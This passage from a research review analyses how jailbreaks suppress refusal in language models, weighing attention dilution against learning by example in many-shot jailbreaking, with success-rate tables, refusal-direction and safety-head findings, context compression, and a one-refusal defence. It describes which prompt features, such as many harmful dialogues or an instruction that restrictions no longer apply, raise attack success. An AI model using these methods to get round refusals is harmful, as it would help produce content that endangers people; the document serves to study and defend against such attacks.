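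Here $r$ is the refusal direction translated into the head's space, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts. The study compared "compromised" heads, which attacks suppress, with "safety-aligned" heads, which respond more strongly under attack than to the plain request. The harmful words contributed about equally to both kinds of head, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The attack text contributed about −1.5 to the compromised heads and +1.5 to the safety-aligned ones.

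The attack text therefore takes up attention and also supplies a signal against refusal in the compromised heads, which neutral filler would not do. A prompt could suppress refusal this way even if the harmful words kept most of their attention. However, the comparison is between two types of head under attack, and both may attend less to the harmful words than they do in the plain request.

An opposing signal could also help explain why some safety-relevant heads withstand removal better than misdirection, as Srivastava and Panda found.

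### Recognition without refusal

Yin and colleagues analysed 416 attention heads in the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B and found that 118 clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Successful attacks suppressed only 21 of these, while 80 changed little and 17 responded more strongly. In Llama-2-7B, attacks suppressed 20 of 82 such heads. More than 60% of the compromised heads were in the first four layers, while the safety-aligned heads were mostly in the middle layers.

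The signal in the middle layers was weaker under successful attacks than for plain harmful requests, with average activation 28% lower in Llama-3 and 44% lower in Llama-2. Removing the safety-aligned heads reduced activation by a further 14% and 18%, respectively, so these heads help sustain the remaining signal.

A successful attack therefore does not by itself show that a model failed to recognize harm. The early heads may fail to support a refusal while many others still encode the harm. For the dilution hypothesis, this means a lower refusal rate in a long prompt could come from a loss in a few heads, with the rest of the harm signal largely intact.

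The results come from 176 successful attacks on Llama-3 and 378 on Llama-2, out of about 10,000 attempts, so they may not represent other kinds of failure. The safety-aligned heads also respond strongly to the attack text, so they might be detecting the style of a jailbreak rather than the harm in the request. Putting harmless requests into the same attack text would test this.

The harm signal can also return too late to stop a harmful response. *HARC* averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response in Llama-3.1-8B. For two of three attacks, the harmfulness signal in these tokens was as strong as in ordinary harmful responses, even though one of the two had suppressed it in the prompt. By then the model is attending to harmful text it has just written, so distance does not hinder recognition, yet it continues the response. Training the model to activate the harmfulness and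 refusal directions together reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.7.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on the refusal component alone. One attack, which rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal component active in a late layer, and the model still complied.

Lost attention may affect recognition as well as refusal. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) also describes the signal as largely unaffected by fine-tuning, but as vulnerable to jailbreaks that draw attention away from the request. It proposes weakening the tokens that contribute most to a compliant answer.

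It is also doubtful how much recognition these signals reflect. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts that some of them refused and others answered. The signal at the end of the request was largely independent of each model's own decision, while the signal just before the reply closely followed that decision. This supports the separation that Zhao's team reported.

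But the signal at the end of the request worked poorly on reworded requests. Zhao's detector, which uses that signal, ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 62% of the time in the median model. A classifier based only on which words and word pairs occur scored 75%. When Mishra and colleagues set the detector to produce as many false alarms as the models' own refusals, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the refusals caught 32%. Training a different probe on 2,000 examples of each class raised the ranking score to 81%, about the same as text-only classifiers. A strong signal at the harmful words may therefore reflect alarming vocabulary more than an understanding of the request.

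Some apparent cases of recognition without refusal are also scoring errors. Mishra and colleagues audited 135 replies to harmful prompts. A phrase search had counted all of these replies as answers, but only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals whose wording the search missed.

### Refusal under context compression

Refusal can also fail when nothing competes with the request for attention. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) studied encoders that turn text into a small set of vectors to save computation. Such systems normally compress a long document and leave the user's request as ordinary text. Here, the encoder compressed the entire request, so the model that wrote the answer never received the harmful words as tokens. The table gives the refusal rates on HarmBench.

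| Model | Ordinary text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 28.5% | 23.5% |

The study examined activations in two models, Llama-2 and Mistral v0.2. In both, compressed harmful requests no longer activated the refusal direction, and their activations looked much like those of requests the models answer.

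These results are relevant to harm recognition because, in the published examples, the models answered the compressed requests on topic. Enough of the meaning had survived for the models to answer, but not for them to refuse. The results are not evidence about dilution, because the prompts contained no filler and no harmful tokens that could lose attention. They also don't show whether compressing a document around an uncompressed request would weaken refusal.

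Information about harm also survived compression. Nguyen and Lin trained a small classifier to detect compressed vectors that encoded harmful intent, then shifted the vectors it flagged towards refusal. Mistral v0.2's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 20.4% to 81.2%, above the 62.7% for ordinary text, and the model still refused almost no harmless requests. They derived the shift by comparing prompts with copies that included a safety warning, so its success does not show that compression had removed the same signal. Refusals may also have fallen because the compressed input was unfamiliar, since the models' safety training used ordinary text.

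### Separating dilution from redirection in a long prompt

In a long prompt, both the number of added tokens and their content can lower attention to the request. The selectivity score $\sigma$ that Chen and colleagues used for guard models can measure these two effects separately. With $m$ harmful tokens and $n$ added ones, the ratio of attention on the harmful tokens to that on the added ones is $\sigma m/n$. Dilution lowers $m/n$, and redirection lowers $\sigma$. Suppose a safety head gives a 40-token request 44.5% of its attention when there are 1,000 added tokens, and 4% when there are 8,000. If no attention goes to a sink, the ratio has dropped by a factor of 19. Length accounts for a factor of 8, and the remaining factor of 2.4 comes from a drop in $\sigma$ from 20 to 8.3. To make this measurement, researchers would need to choose the heads by their effect on refusal in short prompts.

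A drop in $\sigma$ can mean that the added text scores higher or that the harmful words score lower. The ratio of attention on the harmful words to attention on another part of the original prompt, such as the system prompt, would help distinguish the two. If that ratio falls, the harmful words have probably lost some of their own score. An unchanged ratio is not enough to identify dilution, because a suffix that attracts attention only through its own high scores also leaves the ratio unchanged.

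Hiding parts of the added text would test causally whether attention was diluted or redirected. If 10,000 added tokens all score the same, hiding 100 raises the ratio by only 1%. If 100 of them score 6 above the rest, hiding those 100 raises it by a factor of 5. Hiding a random half of the text doubles the ratio on average in both cases. Redirection would be the likelier explanation if refusals returned after a few strongly attended tokens were hidden, and dilution if they returned only after large amounts of text were hidden.

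The masking test of Hu and colleagues would also work on long prompts, preferably with ordinary unrelated prose instead of repeated placeholders. If a 20,000-token prompt weakens refusal just as much after this replacement, the subject of the original text did not matter.

Finally, attributing each head's output to individual tokens, as Yin and colleagues did, would show whether the added text carries a signal against refusal. If attention is only diluted or redirected, the harmful words should contribute less to the safety heads' output than they do in a short prompt, and the added text should contribute almost nothing. If the harmful words contribute as much as before and the added text contributes a large negative amount, restoring attention to the request would not remove the cause of the failure.

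## Telling dilution apart from learning by example

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker begins the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then adds the real request. The model may comply because it continues the pattern, but the prompt is also long, so dilution could contribute.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), studied the attack soon after context windows became long enough for it. Five dialogues had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. With 256, the attack worked consistently, and for some kinds of request the success rate was still rising at almost 70,000 tokens. The probability of a harmful response followed a power law:

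$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of dialogues, $C$ sets how unlikely the response is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it becomes more likely, and $K$ is the value the left side approaches as $n$ grows. If $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the response's probability is about 2% after one dialogue, 37% after 16 and 78% after 256.

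Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. In the example, doubling $C$ means the attack needs four times as many dialogues, but it still works eventually.

The power law alone does not rule out dilution, because the softmax formula also gives an approximate power law. Once the filler is long, a request's share of the attention is roughly proportional to $1/n$. Better evidence comes from a test in which the questions were harmless and the assistant in the dialogues answered them with insults. With enough dialogues, Claude 2.0 insulted the user almost every time. The prompts contained no harmful request that could lose attention, and there is no reason why paying less attention to a harmless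 question would make a model rude. The model must have learned this behaviour from the dialogues.

The subject of the dialogues also mattered. Dialogues about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deceptive content, but dialogues drawn from every category except deception did so about as effectively as dialogues about deception. Dilution does not explain this difference, because both sets add competing text.

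### What each account predicts

The two accounts make different predictions when only one feature of the prompt changes. The table also shows what unfamiliar length predicts.

| Change to the prompt | Dilution | Learning by example | Unfamiliar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: the same number of harmful dialogues, each longer | More compliance | Little change | More compliance |
| Number: more harmful dialogues in the same length | No change | More compliance | No change |
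| Harmfulness: harmless dialogues instead of harmful ones | The same or more compliance | Less compliance | No change |
| Format: prose instead of dialogues | No change | Much less compliance | No change |
| Filler: harmless prose added before the dialogues | More compliance | Little change | More compliance |

The dilution column assumes that attention scores stay the same. Under dilution, harmless dialogues could increase compliance more than harmful ones do, because harmful dialogues contain words that safety heads may respond to.

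Examples may also teach the model a broader pattern, that the assistant answers everything. Harmless dialogues could teach this pattern and so increase compliance too, but ordinary prose could not, because it contains no assistant to imitate.

### Different text in the same space

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these predictions with 50 harmful requests and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The prompts used sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful dialogues, with shorter dialogues in the larger sets so that each set filled the maximum length. The table gives attack success rates for the two models that were most vulnerable at that length.

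| Harmful dialogues | Approximate length | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,000 tokens | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| 128 | 32,000 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 128 | 128,000 | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 86.6% | 84.8% |
| 2,048 | 128,000 | 64.0% | 80.0% |

At full length, using 16 times as many dialogues made the attack slightly less successful, which is evidence against simple learning by example. But the results for 128 dialogues don't fit simple dilution either, because the attack's success against Llama-3.1-70B fell sharply between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens and then rose again.

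Kim and colleagues report that jailbreak success peaked early, often at 500 to 1,000 tokens, then declined, and in some models rebounded near the maximum length. However, most of their prompts opened by telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied. With a different instruction of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 27.6% of requests with no dialogues, 93.2% with two, and none with 16 or more. The growing text may have diluted the jailbreak instruction as well as the request, which would explain why refusals returned.

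The early peak was absent when the models were given an ordinary instruction to be helpful, which supports this explanation. With 256 harmful dialogues (about 64,000 tokens), success did not exceed 10% in any model. With 512, it reached 92% in Qwen2.5-7B, 78% in Llama-3.1-70B and 22% in Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed below 5% in the other three models.

Dilution is a poor explanation for such a sudden jump. Doubling the filler can at most halve the request's share of attention, so dilution would explain the jump only if most of the requests had their breaking point within that narrow range. A breakdown near the end of the context window seems more likely. The scoring could also exaggerate the jump. The judge model's instructions focused on whether the response accepted or rejected the request, so an incoherent reply might count as a success.

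### Harmless and meaningless text

Kim and colleagues also replaced the harmful dialogues with harmless ones, essays, and meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. The table gives the highest success rate at any length, with the rate at about 128,000 tokens in brackets. All these prompts included the jailbreak instruction.

| Text before the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
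|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful dialogues | 10.0% (0%) | 84.8% (84.8%) | 86.6% (86.6%) | 78.8% (14.2%) |
| Harmless dialogues | 22.0% (2.0%) | 89.5% (33.1%) | 70.8% (70.8%) | 59.2% (3.6%) |
| Essays | 44.0% (0%) | 91.3% (14.7%) | 67.6% (67.6%) | 42.0% (16.4%) |
| Meaningless dialogues | 40.0% (4.0%) | 76.0% (76.0%) | 22.8% (10.0%) | 78.8% (12.4%) |
| Meaningless prose | 41.6% (5.2%) | 95.3% (95.3%) | 18.4% (18.4%) | 85.2% (26.8%) |

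In three of the four models, at least one kind of harmless or meaningless text reached a higher peak than the harmful dialogues. Learning by example cannot explain the effect of essays or meaningless prose. But these results show only that such text can help a jailbreak instruction succeed. Kim and colleagues did not test harmless text with the ordinary instruction, so it's unclear whether the text would have weakened refusal without the jailbreak instruction.

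Some of the effects are also too large for dilution to explain. One harmless dialogue of about 250 tokens raised the jailbreak's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%. In the example head without a sink, a 40-token request would still receive 76% of the attention with 250 tokens of filler in the context. The dialogue more likely changed how the model responded to the jailbreak instruction, perhaps by showing an assistant that answers normally.

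Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor, but content also had a large effect, even at full length. In Qwen2.5-7B, varied harmful dialogues produced 86.6% success, compared with 4.4% for a single harmful dialogue repeated 512 times. This fits learning by example, because repetition adds little new evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, success peaked at 32.8% with a repeated harmful dialogue and at 10.0% with varied ones.

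Training may explain part of the pattern in Llama. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful dialogues than to harmless ones, as learning by example predicts. After tuning, it was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported using fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. This could have reduced learning from harmful dialogues without protecting the model against other added text.

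### Harmless examples that strengthen refusal

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) comes closest to varying length and examples separately. Dai and Patel placed harmless and harmful dialogues before 1,404 harmful requests, as earlier turns in the conversation and without a jailbreak instruction. They varied the number of each kind of dialogue and counted every non-refusal as compliance.

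With the total number of dialogues fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B generally complied more as the share of harmful dialogues rose. The total length was similar in each comparison, so length cannot explain the increase. GPT-OSS-20B stayed robust, with only small changes in compliance.

The more informative test kept the number of harmful dialogues $N_h$ fixed and added $N_b$ harmless ones. Dai and Patel fitted the probability of compliance $P$ to

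$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1)$$

A positive $\beta_2$ means harmless dialogues increase compliance, and a negative one means they reduce it. The last column gives the effect of 31 harmless dialogues, calculated from the fitted coefficient.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
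| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

Dai and Patel call the negative effect "dilution", meaning that harmless examples dilute the influence of harmful ones. Attention dilution predicts the opposite effect, because every added dialogue competes with the request for attention. In Llama and Gemma, the harmless dialogues must have supported refusal more than any loss of attention weakened it. The harmless dialogues came before the harmful ones, so they didn't push the harmful ones further from the request.

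This result seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that harmless text made the same Llama model comply far more often. But Shah's passages shared the request's subject and came after it, while Dai and Patel's dialogues were mostly unrelated to safety and showed an assistant at work. Dai and Patel's result is harder to reconcile with Kim's finding that harmful dialogues with an ordinary instruction had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues wrote the dialogues with plain role labels, used public collections of harmful text, and kept only requests that models had refused outright. Any of these choices could have weakened the attack.

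Reordering the same dialogues had a large effect on compliance. With 32 of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. It was higher than when they came first by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Dilution cannot produce this difference, because the number of tokens competing with the request did not change. Learning by example can explain it if recent examples have more influence than earlier ones.

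Learning a format from the dialogues does not necessarily weaken refusal. When every answer in the dialogues opened with the same neutral label, Llama copied that label in 86.9% of its refusals.

The effect of harmless dialogues also depends on training. An early version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good responses, complied more as harmless dialogues accumulated ($\beta_2 = +0.092$). This effect disappeared after further training on preferences between responses. The early model may have learned from the dialogues to answer everything, but dilution could also explain the result if the later training made safety heads more selective.

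### Examples as evidence

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, describe learning by example as an update between two modes of behaviour, one safe and one harmful. With $k$ examples, of which a share $r$ is harmful,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful mode})}{P(\text{safe mode})} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k\left(r\alpha - (1-r)\beta\right)$$

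where $\lambda$ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples. Each harmful example adds evidence $\alpha$ for that mode (a different quantity from the exponent in the power law), and each harmless one subtracts $\beta$. Length has no effect of its own in this formula.

The table gives attack success rates for text prompts with eight examples.

| Model | No examples | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 100% |
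|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 25.8% | 38.5% | 50.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 28.6% | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| Gemini-3.5 | 19.3% | 16.5% | 30.1% | 36.1% | 40.1% |

Six harmless examples almost cancelled the effect of two harmful ones, which is consistent with the formula. The harmful examples contained adversarial changes, so the rates may be higher than they would be with plain dialogues.

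Each example contributes equal evidence only approximately. If we treat the success rate as the probability of the harmful mode, Qwen's results with zero and eight harmful examples give $\alpha = 0.18$. The formula then predicts 36% success with four examples and 70% with 12, but Zhang and colleagues measured 43.5% and 61.7%. Later examples evidently add less than earlier ones. They attribute such losses to overlap between examples, and found that sets of examples covering more categories of harm worked better.

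### Drift inside the model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful example dialogues before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the final token. They compared these with the activations of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts along the two main directions in which those prompts vary. After one dialogue, the request's activation was among those of the harmful prompts. It moved steadily away from them as the number of dialogues grew, and after 16 it was on the harmless side.

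The drift does not support the paper's conclusion that many-shot jailbreaking involves more than distracted attention, because the experiment had no control with harmless text of the same length. The sixteen dialogues add many tokens that compete with the request, so dilution also predicts a drift in the same direction. Repeating the test with harmless dialogues and with prose would show how much of the drift depends on harmful examples.

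The paper's theory does not settle the matter either. It treats reading the examples as similar to training on them, and approximates the change in the request's activation $Z$ as

$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient term from example $i$ and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. This is an average, so 16 equally influential examples would move the activation no further than one, unless $\eta$ grows with $N$. Nothing in the derivation depends on the examples being harmful, so the same reasoning would apply to harmless text.

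### One refusal at the end

The same study tested a defence that adds a single example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. With 32 harmful dialogues and the refusal example placed after the final request, attack success on HarmBench fell from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. It fell from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In tests with up to 256 harmful dialogues, attack success on Llama stayed at or below 4.2%. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, so the models still answered the original question when it was harmless.

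Whether the defence worked depended on where the example was placed. In Llama, the same example lowered the attack's success rate only to 58.0% at the start of the dialogues and 42.5% in the middle. Anil and colleagues similarly found that refusal examples at the start of a 205-dialogue prompt reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after their prompt reduced the rate to 2%, although a warning gives the model no example to imitate.

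Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the defence as a strong training step towards refusal that cancels the effect of the harmful dialogues and moves the request's activation back. But the defence's example comes after the request, so it can only affect the activations of later tokens, including the decision token.

Dilution could also explain why the defence works. The added example puts harmful words close to the decision token, where they may restore the harm signal, but the model can also easily copy a recent refusal. The defence reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks to zero, but these attacks do not rely on a series of harmful examples, so the result does not show that the defence reverses learning from such examples. A better test would add only the harmful request from the example, without the refusal. If that restored most refusals, the harm signal would be the more likely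 cause, because learning by example requires the refusal.

### Harmless text compared with harmful examples

Shah and colleagues compared their harmless passages with many-shot prompts on the same requests. The first column gives the success rates without added text.

| Model | No added text | Harmless passages | Many-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
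| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

Success was higher with harmless text than with harmful examples in the three small open models, but much higher with harmful examples in Gemini. Compared with adding no text, many-shot prompts had almost no effect in Qwen and greatly reduced success in Mistral, so neither model showed a net gain from learning by example. In Gemini, the examples more than doubled success over the same baseline, while harmless text added only about 6 points.

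The comparison cannot measure how much each mechanism contributes, so it does not show that dilution matters more in Llama and learning more in Gemini. Shah and colleagues put the request before the harmless passages, where Llama was least likely to refuse in any case, whereas a many-shot prompt puts it after the examples.

### Both mechanisms in one prompt

Dilution and learning can act together because they change different parts of the decision. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is stronger than its tendency to comply, and the signal starts at 4 and the tendency at 1. Filler lowers the signal to 2, and harmful examples raise the tendency to 3. The model still refuses with only the filler (2 against 1) or only the examples (4 against 3). With both, it complies because the tendency (3) exceeds the signal (2), so neither mechanism is the sole cause.

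Dilution and learning by example can also work against each other, because learning by example depends on attention too. Anil and colleagues suggest that it may use induction heads, which find an earlier passage similar to the current one and copy what came next. Filler can draw attention away from the examples as well as the request. If it comes between them, it may weaken both the learned pattern and the harm signal, and the two effects could cancel out.

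### A crossed experiment

An experiment could separate the two effects by varying prompt length and examples independently. Every prompt would use an ordinary instruction and end with the same harmful request.

| | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | Harmless prose | Harmless prose |
| With examples | Harmful dialogues | 56,000 tokens of harmless prose, then the same dialogues |

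Comparing the two lengths within a row shows the effect of length with the examples fixed, and comparing the two rows at the same length shows the effect of the examples. The prose comes first in the longer prompt so that the dialogues are as close to the request as they are in the shorter one.

Suppose the compliance rates without examples are 5% in the short prompt and 20% in the long one, and the rates with examples are 40% and 70%. In log-odds, length alone adds 1.6, examples alone add 2.5, and the two together add 3.8. The separate effects sum to 4.1, so they overlap slightly. Length would account for about 38% of that sum and examples for 62%. This split would mean little if the combined effect were much larger than the sum, as happens when neither mechanism is enough alone.

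The length effect could still come from unfamiliarity or a general loss of ability. Filling some of the long prompts with copies of the request would test for unfamiliarity, and putting harmless requests in the same prompts would test for a general loss of ability. Replacing the assistant's answers in other prompts with refusals of equal length would test what the examples teach, because the harmful requests would remain but the examples would demonstrate refusal instead of compliance.

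Dai and Patel's experiment already has part of this design, but they did not include prose filler or measure the safety heads' attention to the final request and the refusal component at the decision token. If dilution is at work, both measurements should fall when prose lengthens the prompt. If learning adds a separate effect, harmful dialogues should increase compliance more than prose of the same length does, even when the final request receives equal attention.

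Restoring the safety heads' attention to the final request in the long prompts would test the cause more directly. If dilution caused the failures in the prompts with only prose, this should bring back most of the lost refusals there. Any failures that remain in the prompts with examples after the same correction might come from learning by example.
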